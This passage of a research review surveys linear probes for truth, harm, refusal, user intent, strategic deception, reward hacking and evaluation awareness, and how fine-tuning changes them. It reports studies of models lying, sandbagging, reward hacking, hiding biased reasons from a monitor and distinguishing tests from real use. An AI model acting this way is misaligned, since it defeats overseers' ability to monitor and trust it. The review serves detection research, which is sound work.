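*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) defines a lie as a false statement that a model produces despite demonstrably "knowing" the truth. Marks and Tegmark exclude deception from their study, along with cases where a model gives a wrong answer because the user asked for one.

To label lies, researchers need some measure of what the model believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* asks the ordinary assistant each question five times and keeps only the questions it consistently answers correctly. If the model contradicts that answer while playing a persona, the paper counts it as a lie. The method is sensible, but it excludes every question the assistant gets wrong. All the lies are therefore false and all the honest answers are true, so researchers can use the data to test whether a truth probe still works during role-play, but not whether a probe can tell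 a lie from a mistake.

Truth probes sometimes generalize to new settings. Bürger and colleagues tested their classifier on 26 scenarios in which a model had a reason to lie but was not told to, such as an estate agent selling a house with termites. It distinguished 49 clear lies from 55 clear truthful replies with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

Ying and colleagues found two kinds of lying on which truth probes fail. In their test of sycophancy, the model first answered a science or maths question on its own, then saw it again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred another answer. Ying and colleagues counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Probes fitted on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55. The labels may be part of the problem, since a model that defers to someone with a doctorate in the subject may have changed its mind.

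In another test, Ying and colleagues prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user would then expect false statements, so they counted true ones as lies. A probe that detected only factual truth would score near 0 on these reversed labels, but the truth probes again scored about 0.55. The prompt alone was therefore enough to stop the probes from detecting factual truth as well.

When a model follows an instruction to lie, its answer is the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts the answer could be detecting either one. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) gave two models truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions and found that probes could predict the answer, "True" or "False", in all three conditions, best in the middle to late layers. The paper infers that the factual signal is preserved, but the result does not show whether the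 models encode the truth or their own answer.

A probe may also detect the instruction to lie instead of the lie itself. *The Truth Was Never Gone* tested this by inserting responses that stated no value, so none could be a lie. Probes still distinguished between conversations with different instructions.

Some evidence suggests that lying leaves a more general trace. The detector in *How to Catch an AI Liar* asks the model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie, then feeds the answers, rather than activations, to a linear classifier. The classifier was fitted only on GPT-3.5 models instructed to lie about facts, but it also worked on other models, on sycophantic lies and in sales scenarios. If dishonesty changes a model's later answers this consistently, it must also change the model's activations. A probe for that change would detect a state of the speaker, and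 its direction need not match the one for whether a sentence is true.

### Verdicts on timing, layer and transfer

The timing prediction is the only one that came from a theory of training geometry before the relevant measurements, although the same researchers made the prediction and took the measurements. The evidence supports it moderately well. Truth becomes readable during pretraining, and its effect on the model's confidence keeps growing after memorisation slows, but Pythia does not show two clear phases. The claim that truth becomes readable later when falsehoods are rarer has not been tested in a large model. The smoother timetables are inferences from the other theories, and the swings in OLMo3 cast doubt on them without directly contradicting them.

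The explanations for where in the layers truth becomes readable came after the data. The truth of recalled facts becomes readable in earlier layers than the truth of claims the model must compute, and a general truth direction emerges from one that reverses under negation. Usefulness for later text could explain this order, but so could any account in which a model has to find an answer before comparing it with the text. The order therefore does little to favour one theory over another. The expectation that truth should be clearest in the last layers is wrong for simple facts.

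Researchers made one successful advance prediction about transfer, that adding opposites to the fitting data would help. They reached it by reasoning about the test data, not from a theory of training. Kamiński and colleagues also fixed their decision rules before each analysis, though they later amended one before running that analysis. Those rules define what would count as separate directions, but they are not predictions derived from a theory. The sceptics' general warning has held up best, since probes reversed under negation and failed under dishonest personas and in dialogue. However, it cannot explain why a probe fitted on number comparisons works on Spanish vocabulary. The inputs view could in principle explain both the failures and this transfer, but only if someone measured its ratios νx and νy for truth and used them to forecast α for a kind of statement that nobody had yet probed.

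## Harm and intent: predictions against evidence

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so harm directly affects which answers training rewards. Truth has no such direct effect, and neither does intent, whether the user's or the model's own. If training labels shape geometry, harm should become much easier to read than intent.

### What the views imply for harmful requests

Nobody derived predictions about harm from these theories in advance, so the ones here are inferences.

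In pretraining, harm matters only as far as it affects which text comes next. Texts about fraud and texts about violence continue with different words, so most of what distinguishes each from harmless text should be specific to its category. Some continuations are common to both, such as warnings, condemnation and the arrival of the police. The usefulness view therefore implies that the directions for different categories of harm are only partly aligned, with a parallelism score α between 0 and 1.

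Refusal training changes this at the position where the answer begins. Suppose refusals start with one token and compliant answers with another. The log-odds between two tokens are linear in the last-layer activation, so if the model refuses every harmful request and no harmless one, a single linear probe separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly there, with the same weights for fraud and violence. Strict neural collapse would also shrink the activations for all refused requests towards a single point, making fraud and violence hard to tell apart. That prediction seems too strong even before testing, because refusals often go on to give a reason, which requires information about the category of harm.

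On the sceptical view, a probe may detect alarming words instead of harm, and could do so at any stage of training.

### Harm before safety training

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether linear probes could detect harm in four base models, which have had no chat training. The probes had to separate safe from unsafe prompts in XSTest, a test set in which both kinds contain the same alarming words. "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, but the same question about a person is not. Tsatsos tested each probe on a type of prompt left out of its fitting, then repeated the test on the developer's chat version of each base model and on a distilled version, which had learned to imitate the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

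| AUROC | Base | Chat, frozen probe | Chat, refitted probe | Distilled, refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 0.881 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.958 |

Harm was readable in all four base models. A classifier given only the words and characters of the prompts reached at most 0.728, so vocabulary explains only part of the result. Although these models had not had safety training, their training data may still have included refusals. Tsatsos cites earlier findings of refusal-related structure in base models, and recent web text contains many conversations with chatbots.

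The probes did worse on another benchmark, OR-Bench, where they scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier scored 0.64. They also flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound harmful, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so they partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful.

In *harmfulness directions in olmo*, Maruyama and Pace probed 39 checkpoints of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for harmfulness. The report is exploratory, and LessWrong's automatic filter rejected it under a rule against AI-assisted writing, so it deserves less weight. But its main warning, that a probe can respond to wording rather than harm, agrees with other researchers' findings. A difference-of-means probe separated harmful prompts from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of about 0.9 close to initialisation, when the model had learned almost nothing. When Maruyama and Pace had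 the test prompts reworded, early scores dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8, and the scores then rose unevenly over training.

A better-matched test replaced a prompt's harmful content with harmless content but kept the prompt's structure. The randomly initialised model scored 0.5 to 0.7 on this test, and later checkpoints improved more steadily. So pretraining seems to make harm more readable, but a naive probe would not have shown this because its score was near the maximum throughout.

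### Harm as a label in pretraining

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* is nearly a direct test of the effect of labels. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They rewrote harmful texts to explain the danger and turned the worst ones into requests with refusals. In some runs, they also inserted a special tag into harmful text, with a 5% chance at each position. Some models saw this material from the start, others only after 20% or 60% of pretraining, and others never.

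The tag turns harm into a next-token label. The model should give the tag a probability of about 0.05 at any point in a harmful text and almost zero in a safe one. The log-odds of the tag then differ between harmful and safe texts in the same way for every topic. When this holds, the last-layer theories imply a single direction for all topics.

The results fit this prediction. Sam and colleagues fitted linear probes to separate web texts that another model had rated safe or unsafe. The probes did better the earlier the interventions began. This effect was slight without tags and clearer with them, in both the base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Separation was also greater in the last layer than in the first or middle one. In the sentiment and toxicity studies that Lee and colleagues survey, however, probing and steering worked best in the middle layers. This difference makes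 sense because a concept with its own output token should be clearest near the output.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the tag's timing from that of its quantity, because models that started earlier also saw more of the safety data. It does show that greater readability does not always come with safer behaviour. Harm was most readable in models that had the interventions from the start, but under ordinary sampling the safest base models were those that began the interventions after 20% or 60% of pretraining.

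### What safety training adds

In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain why alignment should push safe and harmful prompts apart. They prove that the losses of DPO and several similar methods estimate a divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between preferred and rejected examples.

One of these methods, binary classifier optimisation, shows the idea most simply. It trains a score s(x, y) to tell preferred pairs of prompt x and response y from rejected ones. The best possible score is

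s(x, y) = log(p⁺(x, y)/p⁻(x, y)),

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of the pair among preferred and rejected examples. The score also reflects how much training has raised the model's probability of giving response y. If the preferred response is a refusal for harmful prompts and compliance for safe ones, then s(x, refuse) − s(x, comply) is positive for harmful prompts and negative for safe ones. The model can reach this optimum only by classifying the prompt.

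The argument may also explain why Haldar and colleagues found stronger separation with examples of compliance and refusal than with ordinary preference data. In ordinary data, both responses to a prompt may comply, and the better one may just be clearer or more polite.

Haldar and colleagues' slides show safe and harmful prompts overlapping in the base version of Qwen2.5 and well separated in its chat version. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) reports the same pattern in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. It projects the final token's activation onto the two directions with the most variance and measures the distance between the safe and harmful clusters. Every alignment method tested increased this distance, and the paper's on-policy reinforcement learning method increased it least.

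Tsatsos's probes detect harm in base Qwen2.5 models with an AUROC of about 0.9, so the models represent harm before alignment. The overlap in the plot must therefore come largely from showing only two directions. Alignment seems to move harm from directions with little variance to ones with a lot. This change is clear in a plot but helps a probe much less, because a probe can use any direction.

Tsatsos's figures suggest that harm became more separable after training, as expected, but by far less than collapse would imply. If scores in each class follow a bell curve of the same width, an AUROC of A corresponds to a separation of √2·Φ⁻¹(A) standard deviations. By this measure, the separation was about 10–30% larger in the chat models than in their base models. It was also 1–17% larger in the distilled models, which got their extra training from imitating a reasoner, so some of the gain may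 have little to do with learning to refuse.

The choice of token positions may explain part of this. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the bare prompt and left out the chat formatting that normally follows it. If a chat model computes whether to refuse only after the prompt ends, this average would exclude most of the resulting change in activations.

### Harmfulness and refusal

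In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction controls refusal in chat models. Researchers have often used this direction to detect harmful requests, but Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent the two concepts separately.

They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn. Only the model's mistakes separate harm from refusal, which otherwise coincide. Harmful requests that the model accepted lay closer to other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but closer to other accepted requests at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that the model refused lay closer to other harmless requests at the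 end of the instruction, and closer to other refused requests at the end of the prompt.

This fits the last-layer argument, since only the last token of the prompt comes directly before the answer.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues also intervened on the model's activations. They appended a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Moving activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while moving them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

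Only the result for the harmfulness direction is convincing. That direction made the model say "Certainly", which is the opposite of a refusal, so it wasn't just promoting words of refusal. The refusal direction left the answer at "No", which is correct for a harmless request but could also begin a refusal. A direction that only promoted words of refusal would therefore leave the answer unchanged, whatever it did to the model's judgement. When a reader raised a related point under the LessWrong post about the work, the researchers replied that the refusal direction may indeed act in a shallow way by eliciting refusal tokens.

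A classifier built on the harmfulness clusters of a Qwen2 model recognised 75% of one set of persuasively worded harmful requests. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to filter harmful requests, recognised 17.8%. This makes it unlikely that the clusters only reflect whether the model is about to refuse. *HARC* (2026) also distinguishes harmfulness from refusal and fine-tunes models to couple the two directions, which would be unnecessary if they were the same.

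Comparing categories of harm tests the predictions about α. According to the post, harmfulness directions can vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. We would expect this if the shared wording of refusals creates a shared direction and harm has no such shared wording.

Maruyama and Pace found the same partial overlap in Olmo 3. Violence, financial crime, other non-violent crime and drugs had similar directions, while the direction for privacy violations differed most. Supervised fine-tuning moved the privacy and hate speech directions somewhat closer to the general harm direction, but the categories never merged.

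Their cosines overstate how much the categories share, because each category's direction is its average minus the average of the same harmless prompts. If two kinds of harm were as far from each other as from the harmless prompts, the three averages would form an equilateral triangle, and the cosine between the two directions would be cos 60° = 0.5 even though the two kinds of harm had nothing in common. A fairer test would compare each category with harmless requests on its own topic, such as bank fraud with ordinary banking.

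None of these results confirms the strict collapse prediction. After refusal training, categories still differ at the end of the instruction. At the end of the prompt, requests cluster by whether the model accepts them, but nobody has shown that differences among refused requests disappear there. Those differences could be small but still readable, like the hidden classes in the experiments with merged image labels.

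Training a model to give a single standard response seems to affect which features it relies on. *Refuse without Refusal* splits refusals into a stock apology and a reason. Training on the stock apology made models rely on words such as "shoot", while training on reasons alone reduced false refusals without making the models much less safe. If every harmful request has the same target response, a model can lower its loss by using any cue that predicts that response, including a superficial one.

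The refusal direction may also be less universal than the 2024 result suggested. Tsatsos describes work by Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) in which how a model computes refusal depended on its post-training method, with some methods producing a distinct mechanism. Theories based only on the final labels cannot explain this difference, because all the methods teach the model to refuse.

### What the user wants

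If a nurse and a poisoner type the same words, no probe can tell them apart, however the model was trained. This limits how well a probe for user intent can do. Suppose half of malicious users write requests indistinguishable from those of ordinary users, and the other half always reveal their intent. The best possible AUROC is then ½·1 + ½·½ = 0.75. A probe that scores 0.99 on "user intent" must have been tested on data in which intent is nearly always visible in the text.

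In typical intent datasets, the benign and malicious examples differ in topic and style as well as purpose. *Latent Undertow* (2026), for example, fits probes for user intent on 29 public datasets. Its benign examples are requests for things like coding help, customer support and creative writing, and its malicious ones include scam messages, harmful requests and attempts to manipulate the model. The labels therefore reflect the kind of request more than the user's intent.

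*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) uses a better design. Each set of prompts keeps the task, type of harm and level of detail fixed and changes only the purpose, which is benign, malicious or ambiguous. The benchmark grades models' answers rather than probes, but the same sets would suit a probe well. Even then, a probe could at most learn to detect purposes that people express.

The views imply much the same for expressed purposes as for harm. A stated purpose changes how the text is likely to continue, and in a chat model it can change whether the model refuses. We expect a probe to find the purpose, but to confuse it with harmfulness unless the examples vary the two separately.

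### Signs of a model's own intent

Pretraining text has no labels for its writers' intentions, but writers with different aims write differently. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) tested whether base models pick up on these differences. A chat model answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives you too much change. In some cases, its instructions gave it a secret desire to harm the user but told it to act helpfully. In others, they gave it no such desire. Amram then removed all answers in which anything looked wrong.

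A base model scored each remaining answer x by

log p(x | assistant secretly wants to harm) − log p(x | ordinary assistant),

where the conditions are short descriptions placed before the conversation. By Bayes' rule, this is how much the answer should shift the log-odds between the two descriptions. Summed over 30 answers, the score separated the two sources with an AUROC of 0.94. GPT-4.1, when asked directly which instructions had produced the answers, scored 0.48, and the chat model that had written them scored 0.36.

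The evidence in one answer is weak. If the answers are independent and equally informative, separation grows with the square root of their number, so 0.94 for thirty answers implies about 0.61 for one. (The same calculation works for an easier case that Amram reports, where 0.62 for one sequence of numbers implies 0.95 for thirty, and the measured value was 0.96.) The method also uses the base model's predictions, not a linear probe, and someone has to guess the hidden intention to describe it. Still, it supports the first step of the usefulness view for intent, which is that hidden aims leave statistical traces in text and models learn to use them during pretraining.

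Another study of base models gives a reason to doubt that such information would have one consistent direction. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) measured how the activation for a word moves when the surrounding prompt changes. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones, with rank correlations of −0.21 to −0.41 between concreteness and variability. Intent is a very abstract concept, although these results concern single words and not a speaker's state.

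### Probes for strategic deception

Strategic deception means trying to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built the best-known probe for it, which *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends. The model receives an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, followed by the start of a factual statement, which is the same for both instructions. The probe learns to distinguish the two instructions using the model's activations on the statement. Omitting the last five tokens prevents the probe from relying on whether the statement is true.

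The original probe scored above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance, though it sometimes flagged honest answers and fiction. With the same prompts, Natarajan and colleagues got much more mixed results on Gemma 2 9B. Their ten test sets gave these scores:

| How they chose the training prompts | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Default honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 on average |
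| Best single pair of instructions, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 on average |
| Best pair for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 on average |
| No instructions: probe fitted on the test dataset itself | at least 0.993 on nine of ten |

The scores behind these averages vary widely. The default probe scored 0.984 where the model was explicitly told to lie, 0.518 on deliberate underperformance and 0.374 on one dataset where pressure led the model to contradict what it knew. A probe trained on instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the last score to 0.697. Deception is separable in almost every dataset, but probes for it transfer poorly between datasets. Choosing the best of many probes after seeing the results inflates the third row somewhat, but the gap between the first and last rows is far too large for that to matter.

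The choice of instructions explained about 71% of the variation in scores across 2,000 probes, while the layer explained less than 3%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes capture an intent to deceive. However, the probes may instead capture the instruction. The experiment cannot distinguish the two, because the instruction is the only evidence of that intent.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) looks more closely at why transfer fails. A probe fitted on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.874 on whether the model would confirm having traded on inside information, 0.706 on its written report of the trade and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Probes fitted on those datasets, using only the 100 directions along which the role-play data varied most, scored between 0.87 and 0.95.

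They then refitted the role-play probe on small subsets of the 100 directions. With 8 to 15 directions chosen using labelled examples from the target data, it transferred almost as well as probes fitted on that data. When a language model instead chose the directions from descriptions of what each seemed to represent, the score for the written report rose from 0.706 to 0.881, but the score for underperformance rose only to 0.662.

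So role-played and other deception have something in common, but an ordinary probe gives too much weight to features specific to the role-play. On the inputs view, this is a mixture of signal and interaction. To use that view to identify which of the 100 directions belong to the signal, a developer would need data from other contexts, which developers lack.

### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. It is easier to label than deception because researchers can inspect the work. Tsatsos, Bergen and colleagues (2026) fitted difference-of-means probes on synthetic examples of reward hacking, and the probes transferred to evaluation environments not used to fit them.

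*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) also reports that difference-of-means probes detect reward hacking easily. Steering along directions from coding tasks also reduced reward hacking in ordinary language tasks, which suggests that the two kinds of task share part of the mechanism. The steering result does not measure how well the probes transfer between them.

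A flawed program can be a hack or an honest mistake, and a label based on the program alone does not distinguish them. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) breaks the problem into three parts: whether the model judges a solution correct, whether it expects the solution to score well, and whether it reasons about exploiting the scoring. If a model expects a high score for a solution it judges wrong, that is much stronger evidence of intent than bad code alone. The study probes these judgements on the same fixed solutions at every checkpoint, so changes in the probe scores cannot come from the model writing different programs.

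### Why intent is the hardest case

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers do not yet have the labelled examples needed to test a detector for strategic deception. Language models can deceive without planning to, as some animals do. A stick insect deceives predators without trying to, and a dog may whine at the door because this has worked before, without thinking about what its owner believes.

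One of their examples is a model trained to assess loan applications. The training rewarded favouring certain nationalities but penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which the monitor did not detect. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may have acquired a habit of writing this way, and the text is the same in both cases. To tell which happened, one would have to change what the model believes about the monitor and see whether its behaviour changes.

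Staged examples add two further problems. A model told to act as a deceptive character may be playing a part without trying to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true, so a statement that contradicts its usual answer may be sincere. Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds, including labels based on the model's written reasoning, and expect each to help but none to be enough.

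The lack of labels for a model's own intent limits how researchers can test theories of training geometry, because the parallelism score and the ratios in Yang and colleagues' endpoint law all depend on class averages. Researchers can compute these averages for harm even when they dispute individual labels, but they cannot do so for a model's own intent because they cannot say which activations belong in which average. They could therefore test a theory's prediction of α on staged deception, but could not check whether it holds for a model that deceives for its own reasons.

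## How supervised and preference fine-tuning change what a probe reads

Two opposing accounts describe what supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation do to a language model's activations. The first is that fine-tuning leaves the model's representations largely unchanged but changes how the model turns them into answers. This is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Laubrock traces to Zhou and colleagues (2023). That hypothesis holds that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and later learns mainly a format and style of response. The second is that fine-tuning moves or strengthens directions in activation space, or creates new ones.

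If the first account is right, a probe fitted on the base model should keep working after fine-tuning. If the second is right, developers have to recheck the probe after every stage, and perhaps refit it.

### Reweighting a direction or installing a label

Suppose a model's average activations for true and false statements differ by a vector u, and activations spread around each average with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If u has length 2, a probe along u has an AUROC of 0.92.

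Fine-tuning may leave the direction u unchanged and change only how later layers weight it. In the simplest case, the model's log-odds for answering "true" are r·h, where h is the activation and r summarises the later layers. The average log-odds for true and false statements then differ by r·u. Training can change this difference from negative to positive by changing r. A probe on h cannot detect this, because h has not changed.

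Fine-tuning may instead install a two-way label. It then pushes the activations of examples with the answer "true" one way and those with the answer "false" the other way, which separates them by a new vector v. If v is perpendicular to u, a frozen probe ignores it. A refitted probe can use both vectors, so the separation grows to √(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²). The same assumptions give the AUROC for other kinds of change:

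| What fine-tuning does | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Changes only how later layers use u | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Adds the same vector to every activation | 0.92, but the threshold may be wrong | 0.92 |
| Turns u by 35° | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Doubles the length of u | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Adds a perpendicular label vector of length 3 | 0.92 | 0.995 |

The comparison works only if the probe's score has room to rise and the test set includes examples where the answer taught in training is false.

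Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so turning a direction may hurt a probe less than the table suggests. Tsatsos found that the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35° between base models and their chat or distilled versions, but the AUROC of frozen probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the distilled Llama model, the direction turned by 35° and a refitted probe scored 0.930. For those values, the formula predicts a score of 0.886 for the frozen probe, and the measured score was 0.897. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", turned by similar amounts under distillation, so a turn of 30° is weak evidence that training changed how the model represents harmfulness in particular.

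### Readable authorship, unreliable answers

Laubrock compared six 4- to 12-billion-parameter base models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo and Apertus families with their post-trained versions. In the first task, the models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Laubrock measured how well the probes, and the models' own log-odds between the two answers, separated human from AI texts. He expressed the separation in standard deviations (√2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC)), where zero is chance and negative values mean that the two classes are ranked in reverse order.

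Using log-odds instead of final answers avoids the common mistake of treating a misplaced decision threshold as lost information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) constructs a case in which a model always gives the same answer, although the right one can be identified perfectly from its scores for the two answers. A probe would beat the final answers there because the model's threshold is in the wrong place, even though the model lost no information before its output.

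Probes separated the texts well, with median scores of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' answers often scored near zero or below. Post-training lowered the answers' scores by 0.34 on average, with declines in 14 of 18 comparisons. Most of the decline happened during supervised fine-tuning. On the textbook summaries, Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 at that stage, then stayed close to zero through reinforcement learning and preference optimisation. But on the chat messages, the chat version of OLMo 3 declined only at the preference stage.

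Authorship is easy to read, since a classifier using only word frequencies did about as well as the probes. That makes the failure of the answers more striking, but it also limits what the result implies for abstract concepts such as honesty.

Laubrock then moved probes between the base and final models, rescaling each model's activations to test the probes' directions rather than their thresholds. At the tokens of the text, the average loss was at most 0.15 at any depth. Many of these probes had the maximum score, which can hide losses, but the loss was also small for the chat messages, where scores were below the maximum. At the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms, the average loss reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. Refitted probes also got worse there in four of the six families on at least one set of texts. The first account therefore fits the results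 at the text tokens, and the second fits those at the last prompt position.

### Negated statements

The second task used Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, including negated ones such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The probes read the last position of the prompt. With 748 pairs of statements, Laubrock could measure a separation of at most 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base → final | Answers, base | Answers after supervised fine-tuning | Answers, final |
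|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 → 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 → 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 → 4.34 | 0.06 | no checkpoint | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 → 4.54 | 1.97 | no checkpoint | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 → 4.54 | 4.54 | no checkpoint | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 → 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |

The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models almost always answered "False". Their log-odds tracked the truth weakly in OLMo 2 and inversely in Apertus, even though a probe could read the truth perfectly in both. Supervised fine-tuning corrected the answers. The Gemma models seem to follow the same pattern, but their base versions gave the two answer words less than a third of the total probability, so the base results are less reliable.

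OLMo 3 is the exception. Its base model already judged negated statements perfectly, and both its answer score and its probe score fell slightly after fine-tuning. The decline was clearer on statements about diverse facts, where the probe score fell from 1.89 to 1.64 and the answer score from 1.61 to 1.34. The first account does not explain this case, because the truth of the statements became harder to read at the position where the model answers.

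Probe scores can also stay perfect while the geometry changes. Laubrock fitted a probe on affirmative statements and applied it to negated ones in the same model. In the base models, the probe scored false statements above true ones, with separations of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, it scored true statements higher, with separations of +0.69 in OLMo 2 and +3.05 in Apertus. Under the assumptions behind the parallelism score α, this means α between affirmative and negated statements changed from negative to positive. In Bürger and colleagues' terms, the general truth direction came to outweigh the one that reverses under negation. A probe refitted on negated statements would not reveal this change, since it scored 4.54 both before and after fine-tuning.

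### Where the repair happens

To find which layers were responsible, Laubrock built hybrids from the lower layers of one checkpoint and the upper layers of another, a method called model stitching. OLMo 2 and Apertus have 32 layers each. The repair of negation remained when the first 8 layers came from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, but disappeared when the first 16 came from the base model, so the weights that matter most for it are in layers 9 to 16. The decline on authorship depended on even earlier layers. In OLMo 2, taking only the first six layers from the fine-tuned model was enough to cause it. Stitching gives only a rough location, because some hybrids did better or worse than both of the checkpoints they came from.

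Activation patching copies activations from one checkpoint into another at chosen positions. Copying them from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 into its base model transferred these shares of the repair:

| Layer | Activations at the statement | Activations after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

In OLMo 2, most of the repair at layer 12 was in the statement's activations, and the base model's upper layers could use them correctly. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how the model represents a negated statement. The result was similar when the statement came before the question, where its activations could not depend on the question. In Apertus, the statement's activations transferred at most 23% of the repair, while those after the statement transferred 96% by layer 10. The two Gemma models also showed some change at the statement,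 with peaks of 19% and 45%.

For authorship, the text's activations transferred none of the decline at any layer in OLMo 2, but they carried part of it up to layer 12 in Apertus. In every case Laubrock could trace, the activations after the text or statement carried the change from about the middle of the network on. Probing only the end of the prompt will therefore tend to produce evidence for the second account, and probing the text in the later layers will tend to produce evidence for the first.

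### An experiment with controlled labels

The comparisons so far cannot show which part of the training data caused a change. Laubrock therefore fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations in several runs. One run used only these conversations. The others added about 2,000 authorship judgements of German news texts, with labels that were correct, random or based on the stereotype that AI writing is formal.

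| Separation of the answers | No judgements | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| News like the training texts | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Training on correct labels made the answers much better on three kinds of text but worse than chance on the fourth, chat messages. A probe that Laubrock fitted on news texts in the base model explains why, because it also put the chat messages in the wrong order. Across individual messages, the probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Classifiers based on word or character sequences correlated less well (0.32 and 0.43), so the answers did not just follow surface features of the news.

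This is the best evidence for reweighting, since a few thousand labels connected the answer to a direction that already existed. But the same training added something new at the last position of the prompt. On newspaper segments, moving a probe between the base and fine-tuned models worsened its score at that position by 2.09 after training on correct labels, compared with 0.22 without the added judgements. At the text's own positions, the score barely worsened. Training on random labels also worsened the score at the last position, by 0.86, without teaching the model anything useful, so the size of such a change is a poor measure of what a model has learned.

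The experiment shows that labels can set the direction of a judgement, but it used one model and small adapters. Training on ordinary conversations did not reproduce the decline that OLMo 2's official fine-tuning had caused, and the reason for that decline is still unknown.

### Evaluation awareness across training stages

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a direction that distinguishes tests from ordinary use. They computed it from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:", and tested it on real conversations and questions from an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in all six models.

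For two Olmo 3 models, they repeated this at each stage of training. The base models already separated the two kinds of prompt, and the scores rose after supervised fine-tuning and then stabilised. The direction also changed after supervised fine-tuning and then stabilised. The cosine between the base model's direction and those of the later stages was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one, or turns of about 44° and 34°. Among the later stages (supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and the final reasoning model), the cosine was at least 0.998.

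Supervised fine-tuning moved an existing direction and made it easier to read, while preference optimisation barely moved it. However, these directions were refitted, so without the score of a frozen base-model probe, we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from strengthening the old direction and how much from a new component. User conversations and benchmark questions also differ in topic and style, so fine-tuning may partly have sharpened the distinction between these kinds of text.

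With each successive stage, adding the direction to activations had a larger effect on whether the model mentioned being tested, even after the direction itself had settled. We would expect this of the later stages under the first account.

Ravulapalli and Chadha found similar timing on a simpler task, in which OLMo 2 had to recall which item the prompt had paired with a name. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 during supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. The model's answers improved at the same stage, with errors falling from 194 to 58 in 400 trials, and then only to 49 after preference optimisation.

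### Lost "I don't know" answers

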